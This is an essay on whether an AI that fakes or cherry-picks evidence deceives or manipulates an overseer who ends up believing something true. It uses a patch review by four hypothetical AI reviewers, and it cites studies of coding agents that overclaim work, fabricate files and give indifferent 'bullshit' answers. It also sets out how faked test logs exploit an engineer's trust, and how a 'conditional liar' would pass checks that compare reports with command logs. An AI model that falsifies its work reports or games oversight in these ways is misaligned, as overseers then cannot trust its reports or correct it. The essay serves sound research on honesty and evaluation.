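# Whether an AI manipulates an overseer who ends up believing something true

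## A true belief produced by a distorted report

People who give technical work to an AI system often judge that work by reading the system's own report. The AI can fake some of the evidence in that report, or choose it selectively, and still leave the reader believing something true. Deception usually means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Manipulation is harder to define, but most accounts tie it to bypassing or corrupting someone's reasoning. A true belief that rests on faked evidence doesn't fit either description neatly. Tests that check only whether the reader reached the right answer will also fail to catch the problem.

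Suppose an AI reviews a software patch (a change to a program's code) before a company installs it. The AI reports that the patch is safe and cites passing tests. An engineer accepts the report and installs the patch, which is in fact safe. The AI could have come to write that report in at least four different ways.

1. The mistaken deceiver thinks the patch is unsafe. It wants the patch accepted anyway, so it fakes test logs. It has misjudged the patch, which is fine.
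2. The indifferent reporter writes the same reassuring report, with the same line about passing tests, for every patch it receives. It has run no tests and has no view about this patch.
3. The well-informed distorter has reviewed the patch properly and knows it is safe. It fakes a cleaner set of logs because they persuade better than the real evidence. Had it found a flaw, it would have reported the flaw.
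4. The conditional liar has also reviewed the patch and knows it is safe. It reports this honestly and attaches the real logs. Had the patch been unsafe, it would have faked logs and reported "safe" all the same.

The engineer ends up with the same true belief each time, but its truth is an accident only with the mistaken deceiver and the indifferent reporter. The mistaken deceiver aimed at a falsehood and missed. The indifferent reporter would have sent the same words about a patch that wiped the company's database. The well-informed distorter's verdict comes from a competent review, so there is a good explanation of why the engineer is right, even though the logs are no part of it. The conditional liar's verdict comes from a competent review too, and its report contains no distortion at all. The trouble with the conditional liar lies entirely in what it would have done with a worse patch.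 (Whether that makes the engineer's belief lucky in some further sense depends on which theory of lucky true belief one holds.)

### The overseer, the report and the evaluation

The engineer is an overseer, meaning a person or system that relies on an AI's output to judge the AI or its work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as one or more people monitoring an AI system's operation and output and intervening when a risk calls for it. Its effectiveness depends partly on whether the overseer can spot errors, which gets harder as systems improve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. The engineer would have little need for the report if they could check every patch unaided.

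The engineer wants to know whether the target proposition, "this patch is safe", is true. The report also conveys other things, such as that the AI ran certain tests and that it thinks the patch is safe. A distorted report misrepresents the evidence, the reasoning or the speaker's own view, whether or not its conclusion is true. So in every version except the conditional liar, the engineer accepts something false along with the true target proposition.

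Coding agents, which edit files and run commands with little supervision, produce distorted reports fairly often. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports from real sessions with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, about 37%. Their wider collection of cases includes such claims alongside genuine work. In one case, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the line of output stating that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." That line showed only that the check had run, not that the code had passed, and later validation found a formatting error. If there had been no error, the reader would have believed something true, but the report would have been just as poorly supported.

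The closest real parallel to the patch review is OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*. They asked 12 agents to review sets of code or text documents and compared each final report with the transcript of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in roughly four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects at nearly double the rate of agents that had opened everything. But when an agent claims to have read a file it skipped, and the file has nothing wrong in it, the case matches the patch example because the agent gives a false account of how it reached a correct conclusion.

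These rates vary a good deal with the task and the agent. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers 14 agent configurations on small coding jobs, each with a tempting shortcut that makes the work look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. The paper separately counts runs in which the final message claims that tests passed but the command log shows that the agent ran none.

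An agent can fake something without distorting its report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks with broken tools or missing files, and some agents made up the missing document, saved it locally and reported a successful download. They classed a fabrication as honest, however, if the agent disclosed it, or even if the made-up content contained hints that it was synthetic. By that standard, a patch reviewer that attached invented logs labelled "simulated" would not have distorted its report.

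An evaluation is a structured test of how an AI system behaves, and its results can inform decisions such as whether to release the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models covers pre-deployment evaluations in seven areas, and the company lets outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions. Two of the results concern different aspects of honesty. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

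The engineer has only the report, but the evaluator who scores the patch review may also have the command log and an independent check of the patch. The evaluator may therefore know both that the logs in the report are fake and that the engineer was right to install the patch.

### Honesty and truthfulness

The AI's statement "safe" is true in all four versions. Only the well-informed distorter and the conditional liar believe it.

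*Truthful AI* (2021) drew the distinction between truthfulness and honesty that most AI researchers now use. A system is truthful if all or nearly all of its statements are true, and honest if it says only what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction and point out that an AI with limited knowledge can always be honest but cannot always be truthful. A reviewer that sincerely but wrongly calls a dangerous patch safe is honest without being truthful, whereas a mistaken deceiver is truthful but dishonest, because it says something true that it believes is false.

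Philosophers have long had a human version of the mistaken deceiver. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells, Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins and sends the guards to the cemetery. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, because a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false and an intention that the hearer believe it. It does not require that the statement be false, or that the hearer fall for it. (The encyclopedia calls Ibbieta's statement "untruthful", meaning that he did not believe it. In the AI researchers' vocabulary the same statement is truthful, because it is true. Their usage is the easier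 one to apply to the patch.)

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to determine what an AI "thinks" about a patch. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. It then measures honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with that belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. The mistaken deceiver does badly on both measures because it says the patch is safe while wrongly believing it is unsafe. Since the lie reverses the model's mistake, what it tells the engineer is true.

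The indifferent reporter fits this scheme badly because it has no belief about the patch for its statement to contradict. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes his view that a liar has to know or believe what is true to conceal it, whereas a bullshitter does not care what is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this in a simulated shop. An AI assistant advised a customer who wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the assistant's private information showed the feature as present, absent or unknown. The model was Llama-3-8b, which is now small and old. The table gives the share of cases in which it told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after training on human feedback aimed at user satisfaction.

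| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, customers in the top row nearly always heard the truth, but the model told most of the other customers the same thing. Its claims still varied somewhat with the facts, though it had become much more indifferent to them. Liang and colleagues attribute the change to a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, not to growing confusion about what the truth was.

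The well-informed distorter gives an honest and true verdict on the patch, but its logs are fake. Whether the report as a whole is dishonest depends on whether honesty is a property of single statements or of conduct. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) defends the wider view, that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. In one of the paper's cases, a woman's new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies that the ex has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. She is being dishonest even though she believes every word she says. By the same reasoning, the fake logs count against the distorter whatever the state of the patch, because an engineer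 who learned of them would have reason not to rely on the next report.

The conditional liar says what it believes, shows its real evidence and is right. A fully informed bystander would still warn the engineer about it, but because of how the AI is disposed to behave, not because of anything in today's report. Friedl and colleagues show how such a disposition could go unnoticed. In their example, developers train an AI to label code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the AI could learn either to report which code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to catch. An AI that has learned to predict the engineer is not quite the conditional liar, because it need not fake any logs, but on a good patch it too would be indistinguishable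 from an honest reviewer.

All of this assumes that someone can find out what the AI believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes lack insight into what, if anything, a model takes to be true, and that honesty then has no operational definition. The mistaken deceiver and the well-informed distorter could send the engineer the same fake logs about the same safe patch and differ only in what they believed.

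### Three questions about one report

Whether the AI deceived the overseer, whether it manipulated the overseer, and whether an evaluation should record a failure are separate questions that can have different answers.

Deception depends on what the overseer ends up believing and how the AI meant to bring that about, while manipulation depends on how the belief was produced. Whether a true belief about the target proposition rules out deception is disputed, and the engineer's false belief about the tests complicates the matter. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and they count misrepresenting information as one way of doing this. They treat deception as a special case in which the manipulator deliberately causes false beliefs.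 On these definitions, the AI may have manipulated the engineer even if it did not deceive them.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, and they hold that all manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. The engineer installed a good patch, so any harm would have to be process harm.

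Nine studies, with 10,101 participants making decisions about public policy, finance or health, separately measured how often an AI used manipulative cues and how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved. The first did not consistently predict the second. The participants were chatting with an AI that had a covert goal, not checking its work, so the result does not apply directly to oversight. But it gives evaluators reason to doubt that counting bad behaviour and counting bad results will identify the same failures.

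What an evaluation should record depends on its purpose. For testing whether overseers make good decisions with an AI's help, it is natural to use an outcome criterion, which scores what the overseer came to believe or do. For testing whether anyone can rely on the AI's reports, a process criterion seems better, because it scores how the AI produced the report or how the report influenced its reader. Yang and colleagues point out that a coding agent can complete a task but report on it inaccurately, or leave a task unfinished and report that accurately, so evaluators need to score the report separately from the work.

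An evaluator could also record a failure without answering either of the other questions, by comparing the tests the AI cited with the command log. This requires no theory of deception or access to the AI's beliefs. The evaluator would catch the mistaken deceiver, the indifferent reporter and the well-informed distorter, and would record the same failure for each. The conditional liar would pass because its cited tests match the log, and the evaluator would have to give it an unsafe patch to catch it.

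## Whether deception requires a false belief

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that you know or believe to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy arrives at other definitions by amending this one, which combines four conditions:

- The deceiver causes a belief. An AI cannot deceive an engineer who never learns what its report says.
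- The belief is false.
- The deceiver knows or believes that it is false. An AI that sincerely calls a dangerous patch safe gives the engineer a false belief, but it has made a mistake.
- The deceiver causes the false belief on purpose. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say that Steffi has deceived Paul by accident, but many prefer to say that she has only misled him.

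The falsity condition makes "deceive" what philosophers call a success verb, one that applies only if a particular result comes about. "Cure" is another, since a doctor who treats a patient has not cured them if they stay ill.

The mistaken deceiver meets every condition for deception except that the engineer's belief is true. The AI thought the patch was unsafe and used fake logs to persuade the engineer that it was safe. Because the patch is safe, the AI only attempted to deceive the engineer about its safety. Lynch describes the same kind of failure in *Deception and the Nature of Truth*. Suppose you think your friend the butler has murdered someone, and you protect him by saying that he was in Hawaii at the time. If he really was in Hawaii, you have lied, but you have not deceived anyone about where he was.

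An evaluator should worry about this attempted deception nearly as much as about a successful one, since the mistaken deceiver's only error was misjudging the patch.

Philosophers have loosened the traditional definition. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim, rather than that he believe it is false. So a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe deceives a woman if he convinces her that it is safe when it is actually dangerous. The indifferent reporter would deceive the engineer about a bad patch in the same way. Other philosophers would also count it as deception to make someone lose a true belief or to stop them from acquiring one. An example of the second is hiding part of a newspaper so that someone won't read about an earthquake.

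Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, give a broad list of the effects deception can have: a true belief weakens, vanishes or fails to form, or a false belief strengthens, persists or forms. None of these happened to the engineer's belief about the patch, because the engineer gained a true belief and kept it. So even this broad definition does not show that the AI deceived the engineer about the patch itself.

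### Lies that turn out true

Lying is easier than deceiving because most definitions of lying concern only the speaker. On the traditional definition, the mistaken deceiver lied about the patch, just as Ibbieta lied about Gris.

A minority of philosophers think that a lie must be false. Carson includes falsity in his definitions of lying, although he is prepared to drop it. Marsili describes a stricter view, now gaining some support, on which liars must know that what they say is false. He traces a forerunner of this view to a treatise of 1586. A deceiver who calls a patch safe, wrongly believing it is unsafe, cannot know that the claim is false, so on this view too the deceiver only tried to lie.

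The majority view, that a lie can be true, seems right. Suppose an evaluator reads the mistaken deceiver's private reasoning and finds that it thought the patch was unsafe and decided to say the opposite. The evaluator can say that the AI lied without waiting for an independent check of the patch. Jesper Kallestrup, who thinks that lies must be false, replies that people confuse lying with trying to lie because the speaker can't tell the two apart. But people distinguish them easily enough in other cases. If you type a lie into your phone and the app crashes before sending it, you haven't lied to anyone, even if you think the message went through.

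The indifferent reporter doesn't believe that its verdict is false, so the verdict is not a lie on the traditional definition. Seana Shiffrin would still call it a lie, because she holds that people who have no view about a claim but assert it without qualification are lying.

### Deceiving someone without giving them a false belief

Lynch objects to the false-belief condition itself, arguing that keeping someone from believing a truth can be enough for deception. In a shell game, a con man hides a penny under one of three shells and moves them around while distracting you with small hand movements. You lose track of the penny. You may have no false belief about where it is, because you don't know, but Lynch thinks the con man has still deceived you.

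One reply is that the con man has only kept you ignorant. As the encyclopedia points out, not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Another reply is that you do have a false belief, but about the game rather than the penny, because you think a careful player could follow the shell. Someone defending the traditional definition can often find a less obvious false belief like this one.

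Lynch's wider condition also needs a limit, which he shows with a forged letter. You believe that Guinevere hates you, when in fact she is madly in love with you. Someone forges a love letter from her, and you come to believe, correctly, that she loves you. The forger has in some sense deceived you into believing the truth, but the deception was about who wrote the letter. Lynch therefore holds that one person deceives another about a matter only if they willfully cause the other not to believe the truth about it.

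The forged letter closely resembles the well-informed distorter's fake logs. If Lynch is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the AI deceived the engineer without saying what about.

Some lies also seem meant to keep people from knowing something rather than to make them believe something false. Roy Sorensen calls these knowledge-lies, and Harris (2023), in *Beyond Belief*, retells his example from the film *Spartacus*, in which one slave after another claims to be Spartacus. The later speakers can hardly expect anyone to believe them, but they want to stop their captors from finding out which man is Spartacus.

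Critics answer that even these lies work by making the hearer a little more confident of something false. Vladimir Krstić disagrees in *Knowledge‐lies re‐examined* (2017). He thinks a knowledge-lie works by making the hearer stop trusting anyone's testimony on the question, and isn't meant as evidence for the false claim. By the time a dozen men have claimed to be Spartacus, the captors have no reason to believe the next one, even if he is the real Spartacus.

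Harris sees the same pattern in some disinformation. After the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, Russian outlets published several incompatible stories, apparently to leave people confused and distrustful. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's distinction between "deceit", which is trying to cause false beliefs, and "deception", which is trying to conceal information more broadly. An AI could deceive an engineer in Lackey's broad sense by burying them in contradictory test results until they gave up on the question. In the patch review, the engineer reaches the right answer, so the AI has not concealed the state of the patch, but it may still have used the fake logs to conceal the real evidence.

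In a double bluff, the deceiver tells the truth in order to cause a false belief. Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, explains that the speaker says what they believe to be true because they think the audience secretly distrusts them. In the standard example, an old joke about two travellers, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, hoping Trofim will take this for a lie and conclude that Pavel is going to Minsk. If Trofim does, Pavel has deceived him without saying anything false.

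An AI could try the same thing with a patch it wants the engineer to reject. It knows the patch is safe but thinks the engineer discounts everything it says, so it reports "safe" and attaches the real logs. If the engineer trusts the report, the attempt fails and the engineer ends up with a true belief. The AI is in the same situation as the mistaken deceiver, except that it has misjudged the engineer rather than the patch. The report is accurate, so comparing it with the command log would not reveal the attempt.

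Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, describes the opposite case, a lie meant to convey the truth. A murderer called Tony is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police come to the door. Pinocchio wants to give Tony away but is afraid of him. The police know that Pinocchio's nose grows when he forms the intention to lie, and Pinocchio knows that they know, but Tony has no idea. So Pinocchio says "Tony definitely isn't in my house". He wants the police to notice his nose, realise that he is lying and work out why.

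Pinocchio seems to be lying without intending to deceive the police about anything. One objection is that he isn't really asserting what he says, since he doesn't want the police to believe it. Another, which Krstić raises about a similar case, is that the speaker may be deceiving Tony, who thinks the police believe what the speaker said. Krstić responds with a version in which Tony is somewhere else while the speaker talks to the police, and the speaker relies on a blush instead of a growing nose.

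The well-informed distorter, like Pinocchio, uses a falsehood to lead someone to a true conclusion. But the distorter's plan works only if the engineer believes the logs are accurate, while Pinocchio needs the police to recognize his lie. Intending to bring about a true belief is therefore not enough to clear the distorter of deception. It also matters whether the person reaches that belief by way of a false belief about something else.

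### Deception without intentions

Definitions of deception that rely on the deceiver's intentions are hard to apply to AI systems and don't work for fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come to them. This looks like deception, but a firefly surely has no intentions about what males believe. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) replace intention with function to cover fireflies as well as people while still distinguishing deception from error.

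Krstić (2025) argues in *Deception and Self-Deception* that a behaviour or trait is deceptive if its function is to mislead and, partly for that reason, it does mislead. Its function is whatever natural selection or some comparable process recently selected it for. Krstić separates this function from the benefit that follows. If someone emails you about a dead uncle in Nigeria to get a ten-dollar fee, the function of the lie is to make you believe in the uncle, and the money is a further result. The sender has therefore deceived you if you believe the story, even if you keep your ten dollars, but not if you see through it and pay anyway.

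So in the patch case, a good outcome doesn't settle whether the AI deceived the engineer, because installing the patch is a result of the report, like paying the fee.

According to Krstić, people can also deceive without intending to. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to dilate their pupils, which made them look more attractive. On his account, it worked by giving a false impression of sexual arousal, but the women didn't know that and wanted only to look more attractive.

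The indifferent reporter might be in a similar position, if training counts as a comparable selection process. Suppose training rewarded the line about passing tests because human raters believed that the AI had run the tests. The line would then have the function of misleading, whatever the AI intended. If raters rewarded it because it tended to accompany working code, the case for calling it deceptive is much weaker. An evaluator would need to know why training rewarded the line to decide between these.

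The functional account still requires someone to end up misled. Krstić takes this to mean moving further from the truth or acquiring a false representation, and he admits that he can't say what counts in every case. A measure from Brian Skyrms, which Artiga and Paternotte set out, is more precise. The information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

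where P(q) is the probability of the state before the message and P(q | m) is its probability afterwards. A message carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of one that isn't actual.

Suppose the report raises the engineer's confidence that the patch is safe from 60% to 95%. The patch is safe, so the report carries log₂(0.95/0.60), or about 0.7 bits, of information about the actual state. The same report lowers the engineer's confidence that the AI faked the logs from 30% to 5%. The AI did fake them, so here the figure is log₂(0.05/0.30), or about −2.6 bits. The negative figure means the report misinformed the engineer about the logs, even though it informed them about the patch.

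Biologists usually add that deception must benefit the sender and harm the receiver. Under that condition, the AI would not have deceived an engineer who installed a good patch and lost nothing by it. Artiga and Paternotte reject the condition, and the patch review supports them, because whether the AI misled the engineer about the tests shouldn't depend on how the patch turned out.

Jonathan Birch's rival account, which Krstić summarises, does not require the sender to benefit. On his view, a deceptive signal exploits a habit that serves the receiver well in some other situation. For example, engineers approve patches with passing logs because this works well when the logs are real. Fake logs exploit that habit by making it seem more likely that the logs are real. Birch also requires the signal to be part of a strategy that selection has maintained, so a single improvised fake might not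 qualify.

Krstić used to think that deception was a kind of manipulation. According to a summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, he and Saville argued in 2019 that deception under uncertainty need not add false premises to the victim's reasoning but must manipulate the victim's response, sometimes by using their reasoning rather than interfering with it. They concluded that such deception consists in covert manipulation.

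This view would suit the patch review quite well, because an AI can exploit an engineer's sound reasoning about test logs without lying about the patch. But Krstić has since given it up in favour of the functional view, partly on the grounds that nobody yet has a satisfactory definition of manipulation. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* also rejects it, arguing that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. If so, showing that the AI manipulated the engineer would not be enough to show that it deceived them.

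### A false belief somewhere else

The forged love letter suggests a way to keep the false-belief condition and still say that the AI deceived the engineer. The argument goes like this:

1. An engineer who relies on a report takes it at face value. They believe that the AI ran the tests it cites, that it reached its verdict from the results, and that it thinks the patch is safe.
2. A distorted report misrepresents at least one of these things.
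3. So the engineer believes something false about the logs, the reasoning or what the AI thinks.
4. The AI intentionally caused this belief, and knew or believed that it was false.
5. Intentionally causing such a belief is deception.
6. So the AI deceived the engineer, even though the patch is safe.

Lynch accepts something close to this for lies. If you lie to someone and they don't notice, you have deceived them about whether you are lying, whether or not you have deceived them about anything else. The encyclopedia describes similar views from David Simpson and Paul Faulkner, who think that liars normally deceive people about a subject by first deceiving them about their own beliefs. The mistaken deceiver succeeds only in deceiving the engineer about its own beliefs.

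The argument does not work equally well for all four versions of the review.

| Version | What the engineer may get wrong | Did the AI deceive them about it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken deceiver | Whether the logs are real, and what the AI thinks | Yes |
| Indifferent reporter | Whether the AI ran tests, and whether it has a view | Depends on the definition |
| Well-informed distorter | Whether the logs are real, and how the AI reached its verdict | Yes |
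| Conditional liar | What the AI would have said about a bad patch | Not on the traditional definition |

In the case of the indifferent reporter, the most doubtful claim is that the AI intentionally caused a belief it knew or believed to be false. If the AI keeps track of having run no tests, it is lying when it reports that they passed. If it reports this without any view on whether it is true, the traditional definition doesn't apply. Carson's version might, but only if the AI intends the engineer to believe the report. The functional account doesn't require this intention, but it does require the right sort of training history.

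The conditional liar does not count as deceiving the engineer, because its report misrepresents nothing. The engineer probably does falsely believe that the AI would have reported a flaw if there had been one. But they may well have believed this before the report arrived, and the AI need not have been trying to encourage the belief. (An AI that was honest about good patches to build trust for a later lie would be different.) Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allow for deception by omission, as when you let a child go on believing in Santa Claus. On their view, a conditional liar that leaves the engineer's false belief uncorrected could be deceiving the engineer. That seems a stretch when all the AI did was tell the truth and attach its real evidence.

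Where the argument succeeds, it shows only that the AI deceived the engineer about the logs, not about whether the patch was safe. Lynch treats these as independent, and an evaluator should probably record them separately.

The false belief about the logs can still do damage later. An engineer who thinks the AI has already tested the login page may skip that test next week, when it is needed. Fehige and Wessels would add that, on their theory of welfare, the false belief can be bad even if it has no further effects, because most people want to avoid being wrong for its own sake and frustrating that desire is itself a harm.

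The argument's most vulnerable premise is that the engineer takes the whole report at face value. A suspicious engineer might ignore the logs and run their own tests, in which case the AI has tried to deceive them about the logs and failed. A busy one might read the word "safe", never open the attachment and form no view about it. Even if the busy engineer would say the logs are real when asked, that doesn't obviously mean they already believed it implicitly, and some engineers would just say that they hadn't looked.

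Lynch's wider condition helps with some of these cases. If an engineer skims the fake logs and stops wondering about the tests without reaching a definite view, she fails to believe the truth about them because of what the AI did. But an engineer who never opens the file would have been just as ignorant if the logs had been real or missing, so the AI didn't cause her ignorance. An overseer can also be a script that installs every patch whose report contains the word "safe". The script has no beliefs about the logs, so the fakes deceive nobody until a person reads them.

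## Whether manipulation requires a false belief

Most accounts of manipulation don't require the target to end up believing anything false. In one example from *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, a mother makes her daughter feel guilty about a minor decision that is none of the mother's business. The daughter realizes what her mother is doing but gives in anyway. Her mother has manipulated her without misleading her.

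The engineer's true belief about the patch therefore doesn't rule out manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat it as bypassing people's reason, tricking them or pressuring them. On a newer account, manipulators are careless about whether they show people good reasons.

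### Bypassing or subverting reason

Literally bypassing someone's reason means changing what they do without involving their deliberation. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine. Fake test logs depend on the engineer's reasoning, because they persuade only an engineer who understands what a passing test is evidence for. None of the four versions of the patch review bypasses reason in this sense.

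A looser view is that manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define this as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The engineer knows the report is influencing them but not that the logs are fake, so the mistaken deceiver and the well-informed distorter probably count as manipulators. The conditional liar hides only what it would have done with another patch. The main objection is that some forms of manipulation, such as guilt trips and nagging, are often completely open.

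Other philosophers think that manipulators subvert reason rather than bypass it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, separates three readings of this idea, all of which he rejects:

- The manipulator creates a state of mind that stops the target from reasoning properly. Officials might frighten the public before introducing a security bill.
- The manipulator stops the target's reasoning from serving the target's own ends. In Gorin's example, a doctor wants a very ill patient to turn down a treatment he considers futile. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive it, instead of saying that 90% do. She wants any treatment that might help, but the way he puts it scares her off.
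- The manipulator stops the target's reasoning from leading to what there really is reason to do, whatever the target happens to believe or want.

Fake logs don't frighten or confuse the engineer, so the first reading doesn't apply. The other two are hard to apply when the patch is good, because the engineer wants to install safe patches, there is good reason to install this one, and they install it.

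Massimo Renzo's version handles this better. He holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, and that the person can fall short either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. The engineer falls short in the second way. The patch's safety is a good reason to install it, but the engineer installs it because of test results that don't exist.

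The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general worry that there are several notions of a reason and these accounts need to choose between them. One might object, for instance, that passing logs are a good reason from the engineer's point of view. But the real reasons seem the right choice in the patch review, because otherwise an AI could never manipulate an engineer with well-forged evidence.

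### Trickery

On the trickery account, manipulation is closer to deception. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, and says a person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's levers away from their ideal settings. A belief falls short of the ideal if it is false, and a desire falls short if it conflicts with what the person who has it thinks they have most reason to do.

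Attention and emotion have ideals too. People should attend to what is true and relevant, so a manipulator can mislead them with a true but irrelevant fact. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that she might lose her job, because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. An AI could similarly distract an engineer by listing four hundred passing tests so that the engineer overlooks the one failure it thinks matters.

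Whether the mistaken deceiver tried to put the engineer in a faulty state depends on the standard used to judge the state. Noggle considers three: an objective standard, the target's own, and the manipulator's view of what is ideal for the target. By an objective standard, the belief the AI tried to give the engineer about the patch was good, though the AI didn't realise this. Only the belief about the logs was faulty. The fake logs would also fail the engineer's own standard, since the engineer wants to rely on real tests.

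Noggle uses the manipulator's own standard, partly by analogy with lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. He also wants people to be able to tell whether they are acting manipulatively, and they often couldn't if the standard didn't depend on their own beliefs. By that standard, the mistaken deceiver acted manipulatively about the patch itself as well as the logs.

Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent. Noggle's choice seems better for judging what an AI was trying to do, but it has the drawback that sincere influence can never be manipulative. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't a manipulator on this view, though Noggle adds that the racist may be doing something worse. Likewise, an AI that urged an engineer to rely on a meaningless quality score would not be manipulating them if it believed the score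 mattered.

The well-informed distorter is an AI that fakes test logs to lead the engineer to a verdict it considers correct. Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks this paternalistic kind of manipulation. Noggle can easily reply that the AI also wants the engineer to believe test results it knows are fake. He has more trouble with an AI that fakes nothing but carefully chooses its tone to push the engineer towards the right answer. He would call this "non-rational counselling" and deny that it is manipulation.

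The indifferent reporter has no view about the patch, so it cannot be leading the engineer away from what it believes. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) extends the trickery account to cover bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, which would count this version as manipulation.

### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees for the sake of their relationship. On this account, manipulation lies between rational persuasion and coercion. Most defenders of the account claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people.

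None of the four reports pressures the engineer, but an AI could do so truthfully by mentioning at every step that forty colleagues are waiting for the patch. Suppose the engineer gives in and skips a test they think they ought to run. All their beliefs might be true, and the patch might be fine. This would still be manipulation under Noggle's later "Mistake Account", as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the engineer has acted against their own better judgment. Noggle counts both that and holding a faulty belief as mistakes, so one definition covers pressure and trickery.

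### Indifference to reasons

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, looks at what manipulators fail to care about. On his definition, someone aims to manipulate you if and only if:

- they aim to get you to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- they disregard whether that method reveals to you any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The mistaken deceiver meets both conditions. So does the well-informed distorter, even though it has checked that there are good reasons to install the patch. It chose the fake logs because they would persuade the engineer, and they don't show the engineer any of those reasons. Klenk makes the same point about parents, who may care whether a child has good reason to do something but use whatever method gets the child to do it.

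The conditional liar is harder to classify. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one they used hadn't revealed reasons. A persuader would have, and so would the conditional liar. It would have switched to fake logs if the real ones had given the engineer no reason to approve the patch. Klenk adds a second condition, which seems to be that any method the influencer might have chosen would also have revealed reasons. The conditional liar fails this condition, and failing either is enough for manipulation. This seems to be the result Klenk should want, because the AI shows its real evidence only when that evidence suits it.

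The definition is broad enough to cover a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils pick healthier options. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and true statements. In his case "Trust Me", someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then they have to leave the country, so they never tell the lie. If you found their journal a year later, Gorin thinks, you could reasonably conclude that they had been manipulating you.

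In Gorin's example "Global Warming", a presidential candidate cares only about cutting greenhouse gases. She adopts whatever positions are popular on other issues, argues for them persuasively and wins, then pushes through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular positions are also correct, so her voters have good reasons and act on them. He thinks she still manipulated them, because manipulators care about whether a reason works, and a good reason sometimes works best.

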